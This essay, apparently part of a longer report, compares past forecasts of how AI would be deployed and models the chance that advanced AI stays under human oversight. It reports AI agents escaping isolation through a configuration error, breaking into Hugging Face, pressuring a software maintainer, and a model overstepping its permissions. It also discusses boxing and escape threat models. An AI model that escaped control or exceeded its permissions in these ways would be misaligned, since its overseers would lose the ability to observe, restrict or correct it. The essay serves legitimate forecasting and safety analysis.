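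Some people told him that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that people generally considered it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure it would help, and that anyone who did so would be ignoring this view out of shortsighted greed.

Critics pointed out that he was generalising from the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, cars apply stability control without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers require a human decision mainly where it is worth the delay.

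Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that was online by 2017, predicted that agent AIs would win out over tool AIs. One economic argument it gave is that a person who approves every step slows the system down and, once the system is good enough, may also make its decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

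Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. It can also choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Karnofsky's forecast held up for about ten years. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it displayed an answer and left the rest to the user. Developers have since given the same kind of model tools, web access and permission to act, and by September 2026 OpenAI was promising an agent to every paying ChatGPT subscriber. Karnofsky was right that it would remain possible to separate answers from actions, since a language model only writes commands and other software executes them. But Gwern was right about the economics, because customers want finished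 work and developers often choose to let that software run.

Karnofsky was further off about who would release agents. They came from companies that tested them, published rules for them and advertised their ability to act, rather than from lone programmers defying accepted practice. Ideas about what was prudent changed along with the products.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is harder to judge. GPT-3 and its immediate successors learned most of what they knew by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world. For a few years that looked like evidence against him, but since 2024 developers have made large gains with reinforcement learning and tool use, as he expected. The boundary between agents and systems that only predict text is also less clear than people in the debate assumed, because GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, as Gwern notes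 in a later addition to the essay.

Karnofsky had changed his mind long before the products changed. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) includes the risks of advanced AI. He gave his reasons in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he had gone on to lead. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also noted that deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, which his tool was supposed to show. The products on sale in 2016 still looked like tools, so research methods were a better guide than products to what would be built later.

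There is some dispute about why agents won out over tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, says that companies make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that engineers couldn't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. The record supports the commercial explanation more strongly, but there is some support for the second, since GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models and also overstepped its permissions more.

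### Sealed off from the world

Some people also expected developers to isolate advanced AI. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares on the If Anyone Builds It site, reports that about fifteen years ago, sceptics said nobody would be dumb enough to give such a system much freedom. They were sure its builders would keep it in a physical and digital box and let it communicate only with trained, suspicious gatekeepers.

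They answered at the time that isolating a system is easy but makes it useless. Developers could bury the computers in concrete, but then the AI couldn't help cure cancer. Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build technology that no human could have invented. Alice will have to take many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI is in effect acting through her, which is a problem even if it doesn't trick her.

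Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea of keeping an AI in a box "quaint", because companies connect their systems to email, calendars and the web as fast as they can. They are plainly right about released products, but developers did try to isolate models during training and testing. Even then, developers often left gaps or opened outside connections themselves, and they tightened the isolation only after the summer of 2026.

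Systems also escaped differently than much of the old debate had imagined. Yudkowsky once played an AI in a private chat and won a $20 bet by persuading a human gatekeeper to let him out. But OpenAI's agents got out in 2026 through a shared software service and a configuration error, without having to persuade anyone. An agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test did pressure a software maintainer, but the maintainer refused.

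Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they say that any useful channel to the world destroys the safety of the box. Some answers are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof written by a sealed system. A simple program could verify each step, so nobody would have to trust the system. Isolation suits such work much better than it suits inventing a drug. But this exception covers little of what developers do, because they sell general agents.

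Their account comes from one side of the argument, and it doesn't name the sceptics or quote their predictions. Karnofsky's post confirms that people in 2012 were discussing a dangerous AI "trapped in a box". But much of that discussion was about whether isolation could work as a safety measure, and people who proposed it weren't necessarily predicting that companies would use it.

### Drexler's services, scored in four parts

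Drexler based his 2019 model on how companies were already developing AI, so it is the closest precedent for predicting advanced AI from present practice. His report came out a month before GPT-2. In 2023 he judged that his abstract model still fitted well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. How accurate the forecast was therefore depends on which part of the model is assessed.

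| Part of the model | What Drexler expected in 2019 | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | Developers pool experience and train centrally, as with self-driving cars | A few companies train the leading models in data centres and serve fixed weights | Right |
| Delivery as a service | AI is useful for the tasks it performs for people | Most leading models are hosted services; open-weight models are the main exception | Mostly right |
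| Task-specialised systems | Broad ability comes from combining many focused systems | A few general models do most kinds of work, with some adaptation | Mostly wrong |
| Optional agency | People can get the benefits without general agents, which offer no compelling value | Agents are leading products, though customers can still use the models just for advice | Possible, but not what the market chose |

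The score for services is a little generous. Drexler counted any useful task a system performs as a service, whoever owns the computer, so his definition didn't require hosting, which is the part that matters for oversight.

His biggest miss was the foundation model, a large general network that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The reason it won is mostly a matter of cost. If a separate system for each task costs $C$, then $n$ tasks cost $nC$. If a general model costs $F$ to train and $c$ to adapt to each task, the total is $F + nc$. The general model is cheaper once

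$$n > \frac{F}{C - c}.$$

If the general model costs $1 billion, each separate system $50 million and each adaptation $1 million, the general model becomes the cheaper option at 21 tasks. Training was mostly cheap when Drexler was writing, so there was less to gain from sharing it across tasks. The practice he extrapolated from therefore depended on low training costs, which were about to rise.

This miss matters for control because Drexler hoped that separate services could check one another, and two products built on the same foundation model may share its flaws. On the other hand, training costs so much that only a few companies have the leading models.

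By 2023 Drexler accepted that language models might make general agents more accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them. He still saw no persuasive argument that single, powerful agents were more valuable than systems of task-focused ones. He could still be right, since companies now divide tasks among large groups of agents. However, these agents are often copies of one general model, so they differ from the specialised services he described in 2019.

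Drexler and Gwern also disagreed about the role of people. Drexler expected human oversight of design and planning to add value, not hinder the work, while Gwern expected people to become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic reported in 2026 that human code review had become its bottleneck, which favours Gwern's view. But people still choose the research priorities at the leading companies, so Drexler's broader claim that people would keep making the strategic decisions has held so far.

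### A small team and a sudden leap

Drexler argued against the view that one project would build a general AI that rapidly improved itself and left everyone else behind. That view rested on a theory of what intelligence could do rather than on how the software industry worked. In 2012 Karnofsky summarised the Singularity Institute's view as being that an AGI would be so much more powerful than humans that they could not stop it. Many people he spoke to found it intuitive that an AI rewriting its own source code would become that powerful. He later recalled that MIRI's staff seemed to consider it a realistic possibility that they would build AGI themselves, with a substantial lead over any other group.

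Parts of this picture have proved wrong. MIRI did not build AGI, and the leading systems came from companies that spent billions of dollars and released a long series of imperfect versions, not from a small team working from theory. Leads have also been short. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the gap between the top American companies at two months or less. AI has not improved itself alone inside one machine either. Claude does much of the work on its successors at Anthropic, but within a large organisation that people still direct.

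The prediction of a leap is still untested, because the theory allowed for a long period of ordinary progress first. If someone who expected a leap would have given a 50% chance to the gradual progress seen since 2012, and someone who expected no leap would have given it 95%, then a forecaster who put the probability of a leap at 30% in 2012 should now put it at about 18%. That is substantially lower, but it leaves plenty of room for a view like Byrnes's, in which the decisive method hasn't been found. The record counts most heavily against the claim that a few people with better theory would already be ahead.

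### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. It extended the trends in language models into a year-by-year story, which he made as realistic as he could.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions completely right for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent roughly an hour scoring them and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact totals deserve little weight.

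Kokotajlo was strongest on technical matters. He expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which the grader counted among his most impressive predictions. He also expected companies to spend money on adapting and distilling their models (training smaller ones to copy larger ones) instead of always building bigger ones. He foresaw AI systems writing notes to themselves as they worked, a forerunner of today's readable reasoning. He expected the results to disappoint in 2024 because the systems would drift into gibberish, but OpenAI's o1 proved him wrong that September.

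That last prediction is a useful warning for anyone forecasting oversight. Kokotajlo identified the right component but misjudged when it would become useful, and much of the monitoring in 2026 depended on that component.

Kokotajlo did worse on society and industry. He wrongly expected the hype about chatbots to begin fading in 2024 and new factories to ease the chip shortage. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions other errors. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and AI-generated propaganda didn't increase when he expected. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, still says Kokotajlo got almost everything right. That is too kind, given the grading, and Alexander was by then working with him on another scenario.

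Kokotajlo also predicted that AI systems would not deceive people in any clever way in 2024, so there would be no obvious warning about alignment. He was roughly right, since nothing that year resembled the Hugging Face breach, but the calm in 2024 was evidently a poor guide to 2026. When asked what he would change in the later chapters, he mainly wanted less emphasis on video games, both as a product feature and as a place to train AI.

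### What AI 2027 said about 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Lifland, a forecaster, explained the choice of format in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details gives people specific hypotheses, even if each is unlikely.

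In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the 2025 chapters of its own scenario, AI 2027. It divided actual progress by predicted progress for each quantity and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as forecast. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

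The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which version of the forecast progress is compared with. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which the graders thought was too many. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but 66% of the pace on their published graph. The two percentages differ because the graph contained an error.

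Speed matters less here than what the scenario said about methods and control, where the graders found most of its predictions on pace.

| Subject | Prediction for 2025 | Grade in February 2026 | What happened later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Developers keep updating models, so training never quite finishes | Supported by several versions of GPT that probably share one base model | Releases stayed frequent, but customers still used fixed weights |
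| Methods | The leading company focuses on AI that speeds up AI research | AI helped a lot with coding, less with other research | Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development in August |
| Security | Training in coding and web use also produces good hackers | Strong when helping people, unclear when working alone | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Oversight | A written specification guides training, with AI helping to teach it | True, but already true when the scenario came out | Developers still used written principles, and agents still broke boundaries |
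| Oversight | Behaviour in real use is never as extreme as in 2023 and 2024 | Doubtful | The worst known incidents happened in testing |
| Competition | The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead | The lead was 0 to 2 months | OpenAI and Anthropic remained close |

The security prediction looks better now than when its authors graded it, because five months later it was clear that models could hack without a person guiding them. The competition prediction was clearly wrong, and this matters for oversight because a company with a nine-month lead can pause for two weeks and keep most of it, while a company with a one-month lead would lose about half.

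Vague wording helped some of the other predictions. The graders accepted more frequent releases as fulfilling the remark about unfinished training, but one reader had taken it to mean something like daily or weekly learning, which would have made it wrong. The prediction about extreme behaviour excluded anything that users had prompted. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users asked and partly unprompted, so the graders couldn't settle whether it counted.

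In the scenario, OpenBrain also assures the government that its model is aligned. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that no one can grade such a claim until something goes seriously wrong. The same is true of real companies' assurances. Some evidence emerged in the summer of 2026, but only about particular models in unusual tests.

Much of the story is set in 2027 and can't be graded yet. In those chapters, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the company later lets its AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of text. The limited looping in Astra is a small step towards that kind of reasoning.

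### Which practices lasted

Central training by rich companies has lasted, and so has selling access to hosted models. Both practices save or make money. Developers relaxed two other practices as models became more capable: having a person decide whether to act on the AI's advice, and keeping the system off the internet. Both make a system less useful to the people paying for it. Specialised systems gave way to general ones for a similar reason, when general ones became cheaper.

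Isolation during training is the main exception. It makes research slower and more expensive, yet developers strengthened it in 2026 after their models had broken into other people's computers. So developers can bring back a burdensome control after visible harm. The stronger isolation has been in place for only a few months, and nobody knows whether developers will keep it if a long time passes without another incident.

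Forecasters have also wrongly expected fewer people and organizations to control AI. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and expected open models to fade. In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one, about open models, clearly wrong. A forecaster who expected the leading companies to control all capable AI would have made the same mistake.

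It would be easy to read too much into this pattern. Suppose five practices each had an even chance of lasting. Any particular rule for telling which would last has a 1 in 32 chance of sorting all five correctly. But someone who tries a dozen unrelated rules after seeing the answers will find at least one that fits with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{12} \approx 32\%.$$

The commercial rule has better support than that, because Gwern stated much of it in advance. But he was explaining why agents would win, and didn't predict what would happen to hosting or central training.

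The forecasts aren't independent either. Karnofsky, Gwern, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Kokotajlo wrote for overlapping audiences and often answered one another, and Kokotajlo worked on two of the scenarios. Thane (2025), commenting on the grading of the 2021 scenario, asks whether it might have been the somewhat boring default view among the best-informed people of the time. If so, its success reflects that group's shared assumptions more than one man's foresight. People are also more likely to grade a forecast that has become famous for being right. Many other forecasts from 2012 or 2021 were probably worse, and no one has scored them.

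## How much weight should a forecast give to present practice?

A forecaster can't get a reliable base rate from the few old forecasts that have been scored. She needs a wider reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. Several classes seem suitable for the release of advanced systems, but their base rates are very different.

Suppose developers have released 50 hosted models and been able to observe, restrict and withdraw every one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For 50 releases, that is 51/52, or about 98%. But almost all of those models were too weak to do great harm. If the forecaster counts only models that OpenAI had designated Critical in cybersecurity, the record just after Astra's release contains one case, and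 the same rule gives 2/3.

Forecasters are usually advised to start with a broad reference class and adjust for what is special about the new case. That works well when the difference has little effect on the outcome, but advanced systems differ from present ones in capability, which may determine whether the controls work.

People also disagree about which past predictions AI forecasts should be compared with. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted those who expect general AI soon to compare their claims with the many failed predictions that some technology or disaster would arrive by a given year, and to explain why the blind spots behind those failures don't affect them. Another reader replied that AI has made measurable progress, while the promises about fusion power may have rested mostly on hope. The first reader's demand is reasonable, but a list of famous failures can't supply a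 base rate, because it leaves out the predictions that came true.

### What age alone can tell us

A Lindy estimate is a forecast of how long something will last based only on how long it has lasted already. Suppose a practice will last $L$ years in total, and we come across it when it is $T$ years old. If nothing makes our moment special, we are equally likely to be at any point in its life, so the fraction that has passed, $T/L$, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The practice will last at least $t$ more years if $L \geq T + t$, which is the same as

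$$\frac{T}{L} \leq \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

The probability that a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 falls below some limit is the limit itself. The chance of lasting $t$ more years is therefore

$$S = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

A formula that uses only a practice's age gives it an even chance of lasting at least as long again, a 25% chance of ending before its age grows by another third, and a 10% chance of lasting at least another nine times its present age. The same formula gives a 90-year-old woman a 90% chance of living another ten years, which is absurd given what we know about human lifespans. No one has comparable data on AI paradigms, so age is a more defensible starting point for them, but any real knowledge about a practice should still count for more than its age.

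### Alexander's estimate for AI

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues against the view that general AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, and chatbots and written reasoning as recent branches. He asks how far back general AI and today's language models will share a common ancestor. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are both critics of language models, but LeCun thinks general AI may still come from deep learning, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

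The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the Lindy estimate gives a median of nine more years until an equally large advance, and a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who is sure that a breakthrough is still needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

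Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the next paradigm might be harder to find than the last because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to exploit, as it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

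His first reply doesn't fit the formula well. Under a Lindy estimate, the yearly risk that a practice will end is $1/(T+t)$, so it falls as the practice ages. For language models it is about 11% now and would fall to 3% after another 24 years. If advances instead come at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the risk stays at 11% and the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-t/9}$. The two assumptions give similar chances of surviving the next two years (82% and 80%) but very different chances of surviving the next 24 (27% and 7%).

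The answer also depends on the chosen start date. Counting from the introduction of written reasoning in 2024, present methods are two years old and have an 8% chance of lasting another 24 years. Counting from the first neural networks, they are about 70 years old and have a 74% chance. People are asking how long language models will last because the models have become so important, so 2026 is not a random moment in their life. This could bias the estimate either way, since a boom can come early in a technology's life or shortly before its replacement.

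Alexander estimates the time until the next great advance, but present practice could outlast that advance, as deep learning outlasted the arrival of the transformer. He also expects companies to stay with language models while scaling still works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have and then resume scaling. In that scenario, the method would change, but the companies and data centres would stay the same.

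### From methods to oversight

For a forecast about oversight, what matters is how much a change of method would affect it. Let $a$ be the chance that developers release advanced systems under oversight if the present method continues, and $b$ the chance if it changes. The overall probability is

$$P = aS + b(1-S) = b + (a-b)S.$$

The table shows the results for arrival in 2028 and 2050, two and 24 years after 2026, using the purely illustrative values $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$.

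| Practice | Age in 2026 | $S$, 2 years | $P$, 2 years | $S$, 24 years | $P$, 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 9 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Describing present practice as deep learning rather than as language models raises $P$ by only 0.02 at the near date and 0.04 at the far one. Uncertainty about the path to general AI matters only to the extent that $a$ and $b$ differ. If they were equal, $S$ would drop out, and a forecaster could ignore the dispute about paradigms.

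How far apart they are depends on the new method. If Alexander is right and the same companies would adopt it in the same data centres, $b$ might be 0.7, and $P$ for language models would be 0.78 at two years and 0.73 at 24. If it instead ran on cheap hardware that anyone could buy, as Byrnes expects, $b$ might be 0.1, and $P$ would be 0.67 at two years and 0.29 at 24. A new method could also make oversight easier, for example by producing systems that people can inspect, and then $b$ would be higher than $a$.

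These are conditional probabilities, which are easy to mistake for causal effects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses the same confusion in ordinary forecasting, where people who ask what will happen to the economy if one party wins usually want to know what the victory would cause. Even if $a$ is higher than $b$, banning research on new methods might not improve oversight. Worlds where language models suffice may also be worlds where a few rich companies lead, and that concentration might account for much of the difference.

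### Where does $a$ come from?

Setting $a$ at 0.8 assumes most of what the argument from present practice is supposed to prove, since $a$ is the chance that premises 3a and 3b (the controls work, and developers use them) both hold if the method continues. If 3a has a 90% chance, and 3b has a 90% chance given 3a, $a$ is 0.81. If both chances are 70%, $a$ is 0.49. The age of language models does not help to choose between these figures, because a method can stay in use long after its controls have stopped working.

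A forecaster also has to specify which systems the forecast covers. $a$ should be higher for the first advanced system, which will probably come from a company that hosts it, than for all advanced systems from all developers.

At two years, changing $a$ by 0.1 moves $P$ by 0.08, while the same change in $S$ moves it by only 0.03. So someone who expects advanced AI soon will learn more from studying how developers use their controls than from following the debate about paradigms. At 24 years, $b$ matters most, but there is the least evidence about it.

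The date of arrival also affects $a$. If advanced systems arrive in 2028, their developers will have few weaker systems to learn from, and new laws will have had little time to work. Suppose this lowers $a$ from 0.8 to 0.6. $P$ at two years then falls from 0.75 to 0.58, which is the table's figure for 24 years. So an early arrival favours continuity of method but not necessarily oversight.

### When might advanced systems arrive?

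The near date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is narrower than general AI, because the company might still need people to choose its experiments, and its system might be poor at work other than programming.

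In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

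which again points to spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and that would cut the wait to 15 months. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that employees probably overestimate their uplift. If the exaggeration stays constant it does little harm to the growth rate, but the present level would still be too high.

The forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR's study of faster research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second milestone is more demanding and closer to general AI, because by their definition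 the AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

They have reason to be cautious about so large a revision. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the 1.7-fold one they now infer. The model may have been badly wrong, as they believe, or the new estimate may be too high. The biggest single source for the change was METR's heavily redacted study of one company.

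Others drew weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will is the main uncertainty. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, according to The Indian Express, but one could still appear.

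In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear answers. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier and AI completes much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies. AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic while agents still fail at many long, messy projects elsewhere.

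The far date comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Under the study's strict definition, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

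The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying the medians gives only about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, because the experts also give a 20% chance that the panel won't agree on it this century. The same rough calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR's findings, and progress was already running ahead of its short-term forecasts. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found a similar pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly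 too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but 18 months of underestimated benchmark results are not enough to work out by how many years.

In the simple model, moving the near date from 2028 to 2027 raises the chance that language models are still the method from 0.82 to 0.90, but raises $P$ only from 0.75 to 0.77. The larger consequence is that developers have one year less to repair their controls.

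These near-term forecasts also assume that no one slows development. Lifland and colleagues said in August that their dates apply if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore exclude futures in which companies or governments hold AI back, which are among those where people use their controls over AI most. A forecaster who uses the dates has to account for those futures too.

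### Correcting for an early arrival

General AI is more likely to be built with present methods if it arrives soon, but the simple model treats the date and the method as unrelated. Most forecasts for 2027 and 2028 extend trends in language models, so if general AI arrives then, it will probably be because language models were good enough. A new method would have had to be discovered, developed and put into use within two years. An arrival in 2050 would suggest that present methods were not enough, since they would probably have produced general AI earlier if they could.

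Bayes' rule turns this into a correction to the Lindy estimate, which puts the odds that the method survives at $T/t$, or 4.5 to 1 for language models over two years. The correction multiplies these odds by a factor $k$, the probability of arrival at that date if the method has continued divided by the probability if it has changed. If $k$ is 3 for arrival in two years, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1 and $S$ goes from 0.82 to 0.93. If $k$ is 1/3 for arrival in 24 years, $S$ falls from 0.27 to 0.11. These values of $k$ are guesses, and the second would be too low if shortages of power or chips slowed language models for decades without stopping them.

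### Correcting for faster research

Faster research shortens a paradigm's life in calendar years. If researchers get through $s$ years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, the chance of surviving $t$ calendar years becomes

$$S = \frac{T}{T + st}.$$

With $s = 1.9$, METR's estimate for Anthropic, the chance that language models last two more years falls from 82% to 70%, and the chance that they last 24 more years falls from 27% to 16%. Across METR's 95% interval for $s$, from 1.5 to 2.8, the two-year chance ranges from 75% down to 62%, so $P$ stays close to 0.7.

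However, METR measured how quickly one company's language models were improving, which isn't the same as how quickly researchers are finding replacements for them. Rapid improvement may even help language models last, because it gives companies little reason to try something else. But people working on rival methods can use the same AI assistants. The right value of $s$ for this purpose could therefore be lower than 1.9, and could rise as the assistants improve.

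The next table applies the corrections to the illustrative model, again with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Values of $P$ | Language models, 2 years | Deep learning, 2 years | Language models, 24 years | Deep learning, 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Date of arrival as evidence | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Faster research | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
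| Both | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The corrections nearly cancel if advanced systems arrive in two years, but if they arrive in 24, the corrections all move $P$ in the same direction and bring it close to $b$. Present methods then have almost no influence on the forecast, which depends on how people would handle a technology nobody has seen.

### How often do technologies jump?

The Lindy estimate gives a chance that the method will change, but not how abruptly. An abrupt change would be worse for oversight, because developers would have no weaker version to practise on. The best-known base rate for abrupt change comes from Katja Grace's search, with the research group AI Impacts, for jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress. The search found ten, including the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

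About a third of the trends the group examined had at least one large jump. The group looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so this share is best read as an upper limit for technology in general. Large jumps occurred at a rate of roughly one per thousand years in each trend, which implies about a 2% chance of a large jump in a given trend over 24 years.

AI has many trends, though, and a jump in any of several could matter. With ten independent measures, the chance of at least one large jump in 24 years is

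$$1 - 0.999^{240} \approx 21\%.$$

Real AI measures overlap with one another, which lowers this figure, while faster research would raise it. Jumps on a measure and changes of method can also happen independently. The study therefore gives some support to the expectation that warnings will come first, but it doesn't show whether language models will still be in use.

### Forecasting each feature separately

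Present practice has features that differ in age and in how they affect oversight. Some may last while others end, which a single value of $S$ cannot represent. The table gives the Lindy estimate for several of these features and the main reason to depart from each estimate.

| Feature | In use since | Chance of lasting 2 years | Chance of lasting 24 years | Main reason to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
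| Deep learning | 2010 | 0.89 | 0.40 | Up: most of the money and trained people depend on it |
| Selling access to hosted models | 2020 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Up: it protects the developer's income |
| Written deployment frameworks | 2023 | 0.60 | 0.11 | Up: laws now require some of them, though companies can still rewrite them |
| Readable written reasoning | 2024 | 0.50 | 0.08 | Down: more capable models need it less |
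| Stricter isolation during training | 2026 | 0.20 | 0.02 | Up: developers adopted it after visible harm |

The last row shows that age is a poor basis for forecasting whether a new practice will last. The developers' new isolation is half a year old, and that alone doesn't justify giving them an 80% chance of abandoning it within two years. A better reference class would be safety measures that other industries adopted after an accident, and a forecaster could look up how many of those survived.

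A forecaster can begin by describing each feature of present practice by what it lets people observe, restrict or withdraw, for example "the developer holds the only usable copy". She then estimates how likely the feature is to last, starting from its age or a better reference class and adjusting for financial, engineering and legal factors. She also has to estimate how likely oversight would be with and without the feature, because some features matter far more to oversight than others.

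Suppose she gives hosting a 90% chance of lasting until advanced systems arrive in 2028, and readable reasoning a 40% chance. She puts the chance of oversight at 0.9 with both, 0.7 with hosting alone, 0.3 with readable reasoning alone and 0.1 with neither. If the two features fail independently, the total is

$$0.36(0.9) + 0.54(0.7) + 0.04(0.3) + 0.06(0.1) = 0.72.$$

Her forecast would fall to 0.64 if she became certain that readable reasoning would disappear, and to 0.18 if she became certain that hosting would end. With these inputs, she should spend her time finding out who is likely to publish the weights of an advanced system.

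Features of present practice often fail together, and then a forecaster can't simply multiply their chances of lasting. If central training and hosting each have an 80% chance of lasting, the chance that both last is 64% if they are independent but 80% if one can't end without the other. A cheap new method could end both at once, so the true figure may be closer to 80%. The simplest approach is to write down a few complete futures, such as larger language models, a hosted system that keeps learning, and a cheap system that anyone can run. The forecaster can then give each future a probability and estimate the chance of oversight within it.

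She should do this separately for each arrival date and weight the results by how likely she thinks each date is. When a company publishes a strong model's weights, or a new design hides its reasoning, she can revise the estimate for that feature and leave the others unchanged.
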